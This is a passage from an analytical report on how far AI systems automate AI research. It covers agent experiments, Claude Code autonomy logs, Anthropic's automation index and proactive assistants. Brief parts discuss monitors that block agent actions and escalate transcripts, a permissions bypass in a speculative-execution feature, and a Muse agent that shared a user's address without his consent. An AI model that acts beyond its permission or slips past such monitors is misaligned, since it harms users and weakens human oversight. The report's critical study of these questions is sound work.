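| What the agents received | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sequence of research steps | Wen and colleagues | Worse than no set sequence |
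| A stock of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance | Wen and colleagues | Much worse than vague directions |
| A different vague direction for each agent | Wen and colleagues | Faster progress and a higher final score than without |
| One researcher's specific idea | Chen and colleagues | About the same as without |
| A different researcher's idea for each of five agents | Chen and colleagues | No improvement |

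The results for fixed steps and ready-made ideas come from preliminary runs, so they deserve less weight. Vague directions may have helped in the April study because they stopped the agents from all trying the same thing. In the August study, the agents began with a shared survey of the literature, which might have given them what a human idea would otherwise have added. Neither study found that detailed guidance helped. When the AI has a reliable score to aim at, letting it choose the method seems to save human time without lowering quality, and sometimes to improve the result.

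The agents' choices weren't especially original. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique. They made up for this by trying many variations, which was practical because each took only about 30 minutes on one chip. If each trial took a month and a laboratory could run only one at a time, 150 trials would take more than 12 years, and good judgement about which to try would be much more valuable. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty with failures that appear only after an AI has worked for days.

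They also came a little closer to a self-improvement loop. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the distance to a perfect safety score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. Sonnet 5 could not propose new training methods, and the score came from the same automated audit whose results it had been trying to improve. Anthropic adds that nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A weaker model can evidently help train a stronger one when people specify the faults to remove, but this is a small part of building a successor.

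### An open question and expert judges

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents without a fixed score. They gave the agents the central questions from two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Members of the original research teams, who had already spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' work.

One question was whether a chatbot's personality can be divided into separate traits that can be controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that sounds when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data has changed. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had internet access, six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips. It had to produce a paper good enough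 for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Before the results were known, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

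The agents also began with reasonable ideas, which resembled the original authors' early approaches. They went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the intended kind could work. One reviewer called this argument "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

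The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, but the criticism didn't fix the projects. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

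In the fixed-score experiments, an agent whose attempt failed got a low score and tried something else. When the research problem was open, agents had to decide whether a poor result meant that the idea was wrong or that they had tested it badly. That decision takes research judgement, which more engineering would not have supplied.

The evidence covers only two papers, and the grades may have been harsh. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the project's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. A software bug also forced the agents to restart several times. But a second run on the alarm question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it had a candidate worth testing at scale.

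AI-written papers have done better in ordinary peer review. One of three papers that AI Scientist-v2 submitted to a conference workshop scored above the acceptance threshold. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that conference reviewing is unreliable. When NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes.

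Of these experiments, the one by Kirgis and colleagues comes closest to abstract goal delegation in research, where a person hands over a broad question and later judges whether the answer is useful. Agents built on the strong models of mid-2026 couldn't do this well enough, even though people had chosen the question for them. Better models now exist, and Anthropic reports a 76% success rate on its staff's most open-ended tasks. But its example of such a task is finding out why training jobs kept crashing, and success there is easy to check because the crashes stop.

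If AI progress depends on original research of the sort that NeurIPS publishes, this failure shows that the agents lacked something essential for an intelligence explosion. They may already have had most of what they needed if progress comes mostly from raising well-chosen scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is of each kind.

### Choosing a better next step

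Anthropic's comparison of next research steps tests judgement one decision at a time. It covers 129 detours in sessions from early 2026, in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems such as a model's poor score on a benchmark. Another Claude acted as judge and could see how each session ended.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With only 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

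These figures don't mean that Claude had better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had done badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models had the better idea only about 20% of the time.

The two results give a rough idea of what would happen if the AI made every decision. Suppose a share *d* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, and the best model wins 64% of the time on detours and 20% on the rest. Its suggestion is better on more than half of all decisions only if

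0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*) > 0.5

This requires *d* to be above about 68%. Researchers presumably go wrong less often than that. The calculation does not account for how much each decision matters, and a single detour can waste a week. Still, it suggests that the laboratory would do better to use Claude's suggestions as a second opinion than to follow them every time.

The judging is another reason for doubt. The judge had evidence that the researcher's step led to a detour, but nobody had carried out the model's step, which might have led to a worse one. The 20% result shows that the judge didn't automatically favour Claude, but in the cases behind that result it had evidence that the researcher's step had worked. A judge swayed mainly by how the session turned out would produce the same pattern. Anthropic could test for this by running some of the suggested steps.

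The study scores a model on whether it suggests a better next step than the researcher's own, so it measures how well the model improves on an instruction, not how well it predicts one. A test of request prediction would use her actual instruction as the answer key, as Tang and colleagues did with their volunteers. The two tests would often agree when her next step was strong, because predicting it would also be good advice. When she took a detour, a prediction test would reward the model for suggesting the same detour, while this study rewards it for suggesting something better. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore some evidence that Claude's research judgement improved, but it doesn't indicate whether Claude got better at predicting what researchers would ask for.

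## Records of how much work people hand over to AI

Researchers prepared the problems for AI to solve in the experiments, but in ordinary work people decide how much to hand over, and their software logs what happens. Most of the published evidence from these logs comes from Anthropic and covers its own products and staff.

### How long Claude works before it stops

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programming. A user types an instruction, and Claude reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. This stretch of work is called a turn. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses turn length as a rough measure of how much people let Claude do alone.

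The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Anthropic suggests that it then fell somewhat because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of work, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at their jobs.

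Turns this long are rare. Somebody who gives Claude 40 instructions a day would see one about every 25 days. A long turn also needn't involve an abstract goal, since running the same slow test on 500 files could take an hour. Faster models also make turns shorter. Anthropic offers a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If generating output took up all of a 45-minute turn, this mode would cut it to 18 minutes, though the user had handed over the same job.

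Anthropic nonetheless infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

1. If turns grew longer only because models improved, the longest turns would jump whenever a new model came out.
2. The longest turns grew smoothly instead.
3. Something else must have contributed, such as users coming to trust Claude and trying more ambitious work.
4. Conclusion: existing models could already have worked alone for longer than they did.

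The conclusion is plausible, but the smooth growth is weak evidence for it. Anthropic also improves Claude Code daily, and better software around a model can let the model do more, so part of the growth may have come from increased ability.

Anthropic's second piece of evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude got better over those months, which would explain both changes, though people may also have been intervening more than they needed to.

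Anthropic also compares its longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure is how long the tasks would take a person. If Claude can do five hours of human work in 20 minutes, a 42-minute turn would cover more than five hours of human work.

An overhang would matter for an intelligence explosion because laboratories could get more research out of their existing models just by giving broader instructions. The logs are evidence that some overhang exists, but they don't measure its size.

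### Approving more, interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turn off these approvals completely in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions people do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic attributes the pattern to people changing how they supervise Claude as they gain experience. Users who approve every command have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one, while users who let Claude run have to step in when something goes wrong. But experience may not be the whole cause. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted Claude more from the start,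 and they may give it harder work.

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. The table shows Anthropic's breakdown of the common reasons, which Claude classified, and what might have prevented each stop.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | What might have avoided the stop |
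|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Predicting the user's choice, or making a good one |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Access to the information |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Need inference |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | Access granted in advance |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission granted in advance |

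On this reading, better anticipation could remove at most about half of the stops. A model that predicts its user will say yes still doesn't have her permission. For the largest group of stops, better judgement might work as well as prediction, because many users would presumably be happy for Claude to pick the better approach without asking. The shares don't measure how long each stop delays the work. A user might choose between two approaches in ten seconds but take a day to get Claude access to a database.

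People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or correct it (32% of interruptions). In another 5%, they had changed their minds about what they wanted, so Claude could have understood the first instruction perfectly and still done something they no longer wanted.

### Who decides what to do

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. It measures who made the decisions in each session.

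1. A language model reads the session and lists the meaningful decisions.
2. It separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).
3. It attributes each decision to the user or to Claude.
4. The user's share of each kind of decision gives two scores for the session.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Typical use therefore falls between a specified task and an abstract goal. People leave most of the method to Claude, but they usually decide the overall approach and when the work is finished.

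Claude takes more actions per instruction when it makes more of the decisions. It took about 16 in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

The 70% figure doesn't show that Claude is bad at planning. Somebody making her wedding website will decide what goes on it because it is her wedding. A researcher trying to make training cheaper may care much less which approach Claude takes, as long as it works. The count also gives every planning decision the same weight, although the decision to start a project can matter more than the next fifty.

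Knowing the subject helps people direct Claude. Anthropic's classifier rated users' expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, while a novice's led to five actions and 600 words. Much of this gap comes from other differences between the users and their work. When Anthropic compared similar work by similar users in the same month, each step up the scale came with only 9% more actions and 13% more output, which compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output from novice to expert.

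Users with more expertise also succeed more often. Sessions with users of at least intermediate expertise achieved at least partial success 91% to 92% of the time, compared with 77% for novices. Rates of "verified success", which also requires hard evidence such as passing tests, were much lower, at 28% to 33% for users of at least intermediate expertise and 15% for novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, verified success was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. An AI that accurately predicted a novice's instructions and acted on them would probably still miss what an expert adds.

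The study excludes sessions that run without a person taking part, although Anthropic says these are a substantial share of activity. People may hand over more in those sessions, so the 70% figure could overstate how much planning they do across all their work with Claude.

### Success on open-ended tasks

Anthropic has more detailed records of its own staff. It reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity. These figures also don't show who decided what the code should do.

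Anthropic's success rates are more relevant to abstract goals. The company groups Claude Code sessions by difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems, where the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer looks like. Another Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

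In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says the work would normally take two or three days. The engineer delegated an abstract goal here, since Claude was given almost no method for reaching it.

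Anthropic notes that changes in workload can cause short-term swings in the success rate. In principle, they could also cause a large rise. Suppose Claude always solves 90% of crash investigations and 20% of vague research questions. If crash investigations go from 10% to 80% of its open-ended tasks, its success rate rises from 27% to 76% without any improvement in Claude. A shift that large in six months seems unlikely, and Claude improved greatly on fixed tests over roughly the same period. Some of the rise therefore probably comes from improvement in Claude, but people may also have learned which open-ended problems to give it.

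The absence of corrections is also an unreliable sign of success, because an engineer who trusts Claude more, or has too much code to review, may correct it less. If nobody notices a mistake during the session, the judge may not notice it either. Anthropic could check this by having people re-examine a random sample of sessions judged successful a month later, after any hidden faults have had time to appear.

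### Six levels of automation

Success rates leave out the tasks that people never give to AI. Measuring research automation requires a list of everything researchers do, and the standard American database of occupations describes tasks too broadly to provide one. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything in AI research.

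Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list. It has six broad categories that follow the research cycle, each divided into several subcategories, with over sixty tasks in total. The "Run" category includes monitoring training runs, looking after hardware and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI tried to split tasks when some parts might be automated much earlier than others. It was particularly careful with tasks that need research judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe.

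Epoch AI then rated, on a scale from 0 to 5, how far current AI automates each task. Anthropic calls these levels AL0 to AL5. The last column below applies them to an invented case.

| Level | What AI does | Example: a training run keeps slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | An engineer finds and fixes the fault |
| AL1 | Gives occasional help without changing how people work | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
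| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script to plot the speed, and she checks it |
| AL3 | Does large parts under close human direction | She tells AI which causes to test, then chooses the next tests |
| AL4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks AI to fix the slowdown, then approves the repair |
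| AL5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices the slowdown, repairs it and restarts the run |

AL4 is close to abstract goal delegation. AL5 can also involve unprompted action, because someone or something has to notice the slowdown before anyone asks for a repair. But AL5 doesn't require request prediction, since the AI can watch the training run instead of guessing what the engineer will type.

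Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and points out that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over to start an intelligence explosion. AI systems might never need to write memos for one another, for instance, so people could keep doing that task forever without slowing progress. But a single task stuck at AL2 could delay all the rest. AI might also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research and so aren't on the list.

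### Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale to build a prototype R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal records of its AI research, including Slack messages and other documentation. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

On the index, 26% of the work was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and roughly two thirds was still at AL3, where humans direct the AI closely. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5. According to Mint, AL5 would require an AI to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

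This is the most direct published measure of how often a leading laboratory gives AI abstract goals. The rise is large, but part of it may come from how the scale works. Suppose Claude used to need four corrections on a typical task and now needs two. If raters treat three corrections as the boundary between close direction and supervision, many tasks move from AL3 to AL4 at once, even though people still make half as many corrections as before.

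New work can also raise the share of tasks that Claude leads. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites such long-postponed jobs as examples of work that would not otherwise have happened. If a laboratory did 100 tasks under close human direction and then added 35 clean-up tasks led by Claude, Claude would lead 26% of the tasks even though people had handed over none of their original work.

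Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the 26% figure "the clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figure is better evidence of how much work Anthropic delegates to AI than of how much faster its research goes. If the work Claude leads had once taken 26% of the research time and now took none, while everything else stayed the same, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the rest of the work, or smaller, since people still supervise the work Claude leads.

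Using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is another weakness. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. AI raters' errors may not favour Claude, but incomplete records could lead any rater to give it too much credit. For example, Slack messages may capture a request and its result but miss a lunch conversation in which two researchers chose the approach.

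Anthropic also has reasons to care how the 26% figure looks. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to see AI doing more of the work, but a high number could draw attention from regulators. It isn't clear which pressure is stronger. The company's admission that it has no work at AL5 is easier to believe than the exact 26%, because it doesn't depend on fine distinctions by the raters.

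People had also handed over much of the checking. Around 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. That low rate is reassuring only if the monitor detects bad actions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases, or one flagged transcript in 2,000, reached a person.

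### OpenAI's research intern

The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities.

The definition sets a high standard for how long a task is but a low one for how open-ended it is, so an AI could qualify by running a long list of experiments that a researcher had described exactly. Anthropic's AL4 requires a high-level request but sets no minimum length, so a vague job that takes a person an hour could count. Readers therefore can't tell from the two companies' claims which one is closer to automating research.

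OpenAI's agents also needed human intervention on more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Needing that help fits the definition, since an intern can have a supervisor. It would also fit AL4, because Epoch AI's description of that level includes a person who corrects the work along the way.

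A count of interventions gives the same weight to a researcher pressing "continue" after a computer fault as to her noticing that the agent has misunderstood the experiment and is about to waste a week. If most interventions are of the first kind, better software could remove them quickly. If most are of the second kind, the agents lack research judgement, and predicting the researcher's next message would help only if the AI could predict that she was about to spot the mistake.

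### Outside checks since September

METR's investigation of Anthropic, a partial check on the index, found that AI contributes mostly as an assistant, which is consistent with the absence of AL5 work in the index. But METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express.

METR had much better access than other outsiders, and Lorica says it interviewed roughly 15 employees, but it still relied partly on what Anthropic's staff told it.

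The staff's estimates of their own productivity have risen very quickly. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold gain. The twelvefold average in October was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats the October answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them. Anthropic cites METR research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

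Sam McCandlish promised in November that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, ETV Bharat reported. Repeating the automation index with the same tasks and raters would be especially useful, because if the share of AL4 work kept rising, new kinds of work could not explain the increase.

### Better records

Epoch AI suggests that laboratories could use its task list to ask researchers how much AI helps with each task, or to classify their usage logs by task. The classified logs would have separate entries for writing experiment code and deciding which experiment to run next, which would make them particularly useful for seeing how much people still direct the research. If AI took over nearly all the coding while people kept choosing the experiments, an average across all tasks could hide that difference.

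Other companies can measure some of this without an AI laboratory's cooperation. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines logs from Claude Code with productivity measures from GitHub, where many programmers store their code. Matching long turns to what happened to the code afterwards could show whether more autonomy leads to more useful work. However, the data are proprietary, and most of the decisions that matter in AI research never appear on GitHub.

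None of these measures covers how well a model predicts requests, although developers could easily test this with the logs. After each turn, a model could record, without showing the user, what it expects her to ask next, and the developer could compare that guess with her next message.

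## Assistants that act before they are asked

Anthropic's Claude Code has a feature called prompt suggestions, which predicts what the user will ask next and displays the prediction. It is probably the purest case of request prediction in a product on sale. Several companies released broader personal assistants in autumn 2026. These monitor a person's email, calendar and other apps, and provide work or advice that the person didn't request.

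### Claude Code's guess at the next prompt

*Interactive mode*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, describes how the program suggests what to type. When a user opens a session, Claude Code shows a greyed-out example command in the input box. It bases the example on the project's history of code changes, so the command concerns files she has worked on recently. After Claude replies, the program can suggest her next message based on the conversation. If she asked for a sign-up form and tests, and Claude has only built the form, the program might suggest writing the tests.

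She can press Tab or the right arrow key to put the suggestion in the box, then Enter to send it. If she starts typing, the suggestion disappears. Each suggestion takes a short extra request to the model she is already using, which costs little because the model can reuse its stored processing of the conversation. When that stored processing has expired, Claude Code skips the suggestion to save money.

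Claude Code also makes no suggestion after a reply that ended in an error, or in plan mode, where Claude works out an approach before changing any files. Anthropic doesn't explain these exceptions, but in both cases the user's next instruction is likely to need some thought. The feature seems best suited to steps that the user has already mentioned or that nearly everyone takes next. Typing "now run the tests" takes a few seconds, so a correct guess saves a research director very little time. She spends most of her time deciding what to do, and she still has to decide whether the suggestion is right.

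A program could save more time by starting on its guess while the user thinks. Qwen Code, a similar agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, appears to do this. Qwen's *Prompt Suggestion Implementation Status* lists a feature called speculation, which uses a copy-on-write overlay, a scratch layer where a program can change files without touching the originals. When the speculation finishes, the program generates another suggestion. This closely resembles the cautious way of working ahead, in which the AI discards its work if the guess was wrong. Even discarded work can do harm if it escapes the scratch layer, and the developers' list of fixed bugs includes a permissions bypass.

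### Accepting a suggestion and having been about to make it

Anthropic's description of prompt suggestions gives no acceptance rate. The program does track whether people use the suggestions, since it shows fewer to someone who has left many in a row unused. But an acceptance rate could differ greatly from the share of correct predictions. The table uses invented numbers to show how 100 suggestions to one user might turn out.

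| | She was about to ask for this | She was about to ask for something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts the suggestion | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| She types her own message | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

She accepts 30 of the 100 suggestions, though only 20 correctly predicted her request. She accepts 16 that did not, either because she liked the suggestion better than her own idea or because it was good enough and pressing Tab was easier. Another six predicted her request correctly, but she typed the message anyway. A user who always types her own messages would have an acceptance rate of zero, however good the predictions were.

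Showing fewer suggestions to people who ignore them also raises the average acceptance rate. Suppose one user accepts 40% of suggestions and another accepts 5%. If each sees 100, the overall rate is 22.5%. If the program cuts the second user's suggestions to 20, the overall rate rises to about 34%, even though the predictions are no better.

Comparing hidden guesses with what people type next would avoid both problems. Outsiders could do this too, because Claude Code can output its suggestions as data when run from a script. A researcher could build an interface that records these guesses without showing them to the user.

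The 16 accepted suggestions that she had not been about to make herself are arguably the most valuable. They are evidence of judgement if they led to better work than her own ideas would have. But the acceptance rate counts equally any that she accepted because she was tired, and those may have made the work worse.

Claude Code has another optional feature, "You should know", designed to give this kind of help. As Claude works on a long task, a second agent rereads the conversation from time to time and looks for one thing the user might have missed, such as a tradeoff Claude made without mentioning it or a result that looks wrong. The agent can't open files or change what Claude does. It only shows the user a short note, which Claude doesn't see unless the user passes it on.

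Spotting a suspicious result is part of research judgement, so this feature is closer to what a laboratory needs than a guess at the next prompt is. It also collects better feedback. The user can reply that she already knew the point, which means the agent found something true but told her too late, or she can dismiss the note, which might mean it was wrong, trivial or badly timed. With both responses, a developer could begin to separate good judgement from good knowledge of the user, which a plain "accept" button doesn't allow.

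### From a morning summary to an agent that never stops

ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI released to Pro subscribers in September 2025, was an early consumer product of this type. Once a day it did research based on a user's past chats, and on their email and calendar if they connected them. It presented the results as a set of cards but did not do errands for the user.

Google had shown a similar idea that year. In a demonstration, its Gemini assistant found an upcoming test in a student's calendar and made her a practice quiz, much like the assistant that makes flashcards on Tuesday. Tech Times (2026) reported in April that a test version of Google's app contained an unreleased feature called Proactive Assistance, and that Google had renamed its "Your Day" feed "Daily Brief". Google hadn't confirmed the feature at that point, so the report is only evidence of what the company was building.

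In May 2026 Cat Wu, who leads product development for Claude Code at Anthropic, told TechCrunch that proactivity was the next major step for AI assistants. According to NDTV, she expected a Claude that understands what a person works on and "just sets up some of these automations for you". Her examples of what people already automate were repetitive jobs such as drafting replies and customer service. If someone asks for a summary of customer complaints every Monday, it is easy to guess what she will want next Monday. A laboratory has some work like this, such as testing each new version of a model on the same benchmarks, but a new line of research has no past requests to learn from. Wu also said that people would still need expert knowledge to supervise these systems and notice their mistakes.

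Meta released its assistant, Muse, in September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that takes on a goal, helps the user make a plan and then "advances the work on its own". It remembers details the user mentioned once and makes suggestions from them. For instance, it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. OpenAI followed with agents called dots on 29 September, and Anthropic released Claude Duet for professionals and small-business owners in October.

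| Assistant | What it reads | What sets it off | What it may do alone | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive Assistance (Google) | Apps the user chooses, and notifications and the screen if she allows it | Her schedule, a notification or what is on screen | Make suggestions | Seen only in a test version in April 2026 |
| Muse (Meta) | Its memory of the user, and services such as email, calendar and Instagram | A goal, a change in a long task, or a remembered detail | Plan, browse and suggest, but not send email or buy things | Released in the US in September 2026 |
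| Dots (OpenAI) | Connected apps, including health and financial data if the user shares them | A goal, a schedule, or new information in an app | Read and take private notes when it has no task; it needs approval for purchases | Released in September 2026, and on the cheaper Plus plan worldwide since December |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | Email, calendar and other connected apps | A morning briefing, and checks every few hours | Draft replies and build files, but not send, pay, sign or delete | US preview with a waiting list since October 2026 |

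The details come from the companies' own descriptions and from press reports. Shivam (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent can book, buy, and browse for you*, lists the services that Muse connects to, and ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) quotes Anthropic on when Duet asks before acting. A company's account of its own safeguards doesn't prove that the product always behaves as intended.

### Looking without acting

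The makers have mostly dealt with the risk of bad guesses by letting an assistant gather information while limiting the actions it can take. A dot with no assigned task does what OpenAI calls proactive research. According to the company's help page, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the research tools can read sources the user has permitted and save notes, but they can't message other people, change anything in an app or control a browser. Users can write rules that give a dot more freedom in its other work, but those rules can't loosen these limits.

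A wrong guess therefore does little harm. If a dot misunderstands an email and spends the night reading about boilers, the only loss is some of OpenAI's computing. The user may not be able to correct the misunderstanding, though. At launch, users couldn't view or edit a dot's individual memories, and could delete them only by resetting the whole dot.

Duet reduces disruption differently, by saving items for a morning briefing. Suppose a useful item saves someone 20 minutes. If an unwanted immediate alert makes her lose five minutes of concentration, then under the intervention rule the assistant should be at least 20% sure she will find the item useful before alerting her. Reading one more line in a briefing might take her only 15 seconds, so an item needs just over a 1% chance of being useful to be included. But a morning briefing comes too late for something that happens at eleven and matters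 by noon, so the assistant has to judge urgency. Rooprai reports in *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* that Anthropic acknowledges Duet can get this wrong.

An assistant may predict the next step correctly and still lack permission to take it. Adnkronos' *OpenAI lancia Dots, gli assistenti che lavorano in background* mentions a Muse user who said the agent had given his address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without his knowledge. If this one person's account is accurate, Muse may have predicted the next step correctly, since a buyer collecting an item needs an address. The seller would still have wanted to decide when to share it and with whom.

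Each company therefore adds another safeguard between the assistant's guess and its action. Meta runs a separate agent, the Sentinel, that must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. OpenAI automatically checks a dot's actions against the user's rules. Anthropic forbids some actions outright. According to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*, Duet may not trade stocks or move money between accounts even if its user agrees.

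Assistants can also save time by handling permission better, without getting better at prediction. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* reports that dots have become less likely to ask for permission that a user has already given. The same fix would help an AI research agent that waits all night for someone to approve a routine test run.

### Why a forgotten invoice is not a predicted request

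OpenAI says that its personal agents, called dots, bring people finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask". In the company's main example, retold in Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved.

This is an impressive example of inferring a need, but predicting requests would have failed here. The tester had forgotten about the invoice, so he wasn't going to ask for it. A model that predicted his next message perfectly would have predicted a message about something else, and he would have gone unpaid.

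Some of OpenAI's other examples involve even less prediction. A dot can keep looking for apartments that fit a user's budget and preferences, which the user has to tell it or it has to find in the user's data. Once the user has given it the job, it sends apartments without being asked again, but each one is still a response to the original request, even weeks later.

This use of a dot is mostly goal delegation. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give dots goals and define what they may do on their own. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* also reports that the user sets goals and boundaries, and the dot works out what happens next. An assistant that knows its user wants a cheaper internet bill can choose the next step without predicting what she would type. This fits the earlier result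 that broad goals and request prediction are two ways to save the same time. The companies seem to have relied more on goals, which makes sense if models are better at pursuing a stated aim than at guessing the next request.

### Errands and research

A dot can easily notice a rise in an internet bill by comparing it with last month's. The other errands also involve departures from something in the records: an article without an invoice, two shifts at the same hour, and a television that now costs $300 less. Once the assistant notices one of these, the right response is usually obvious.

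In an AI laboratory, a training run might stop at midnight, a table might lack a result, or a new model might score lower than the old one on a test it should pass. An assistant that caught all of these problems without being asked would be very useful, and OpenAI appears to have something like it. According to the company's launch post, quoted by Reynar (2026) in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, dots inside OpenAI "immediately start investigating" when a bug appears in Slack. This is the most relevant example for a question about AI research, because the user is a leading laboratory and the work is software engineering. The dots don't act entirely unprompted, though, since somebody has to report the bug first.

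The time this saves has a simple limit. Suppose a researcher reports a bug at 11 in the evening, and the engineer who would deal with it starts work at 9 the next morning. If the investigation takes an AI *w* hours, and the engineer would have started the same investigation on arrival, then starting at once saves

time saved = the smaller of *w* and 10 hours

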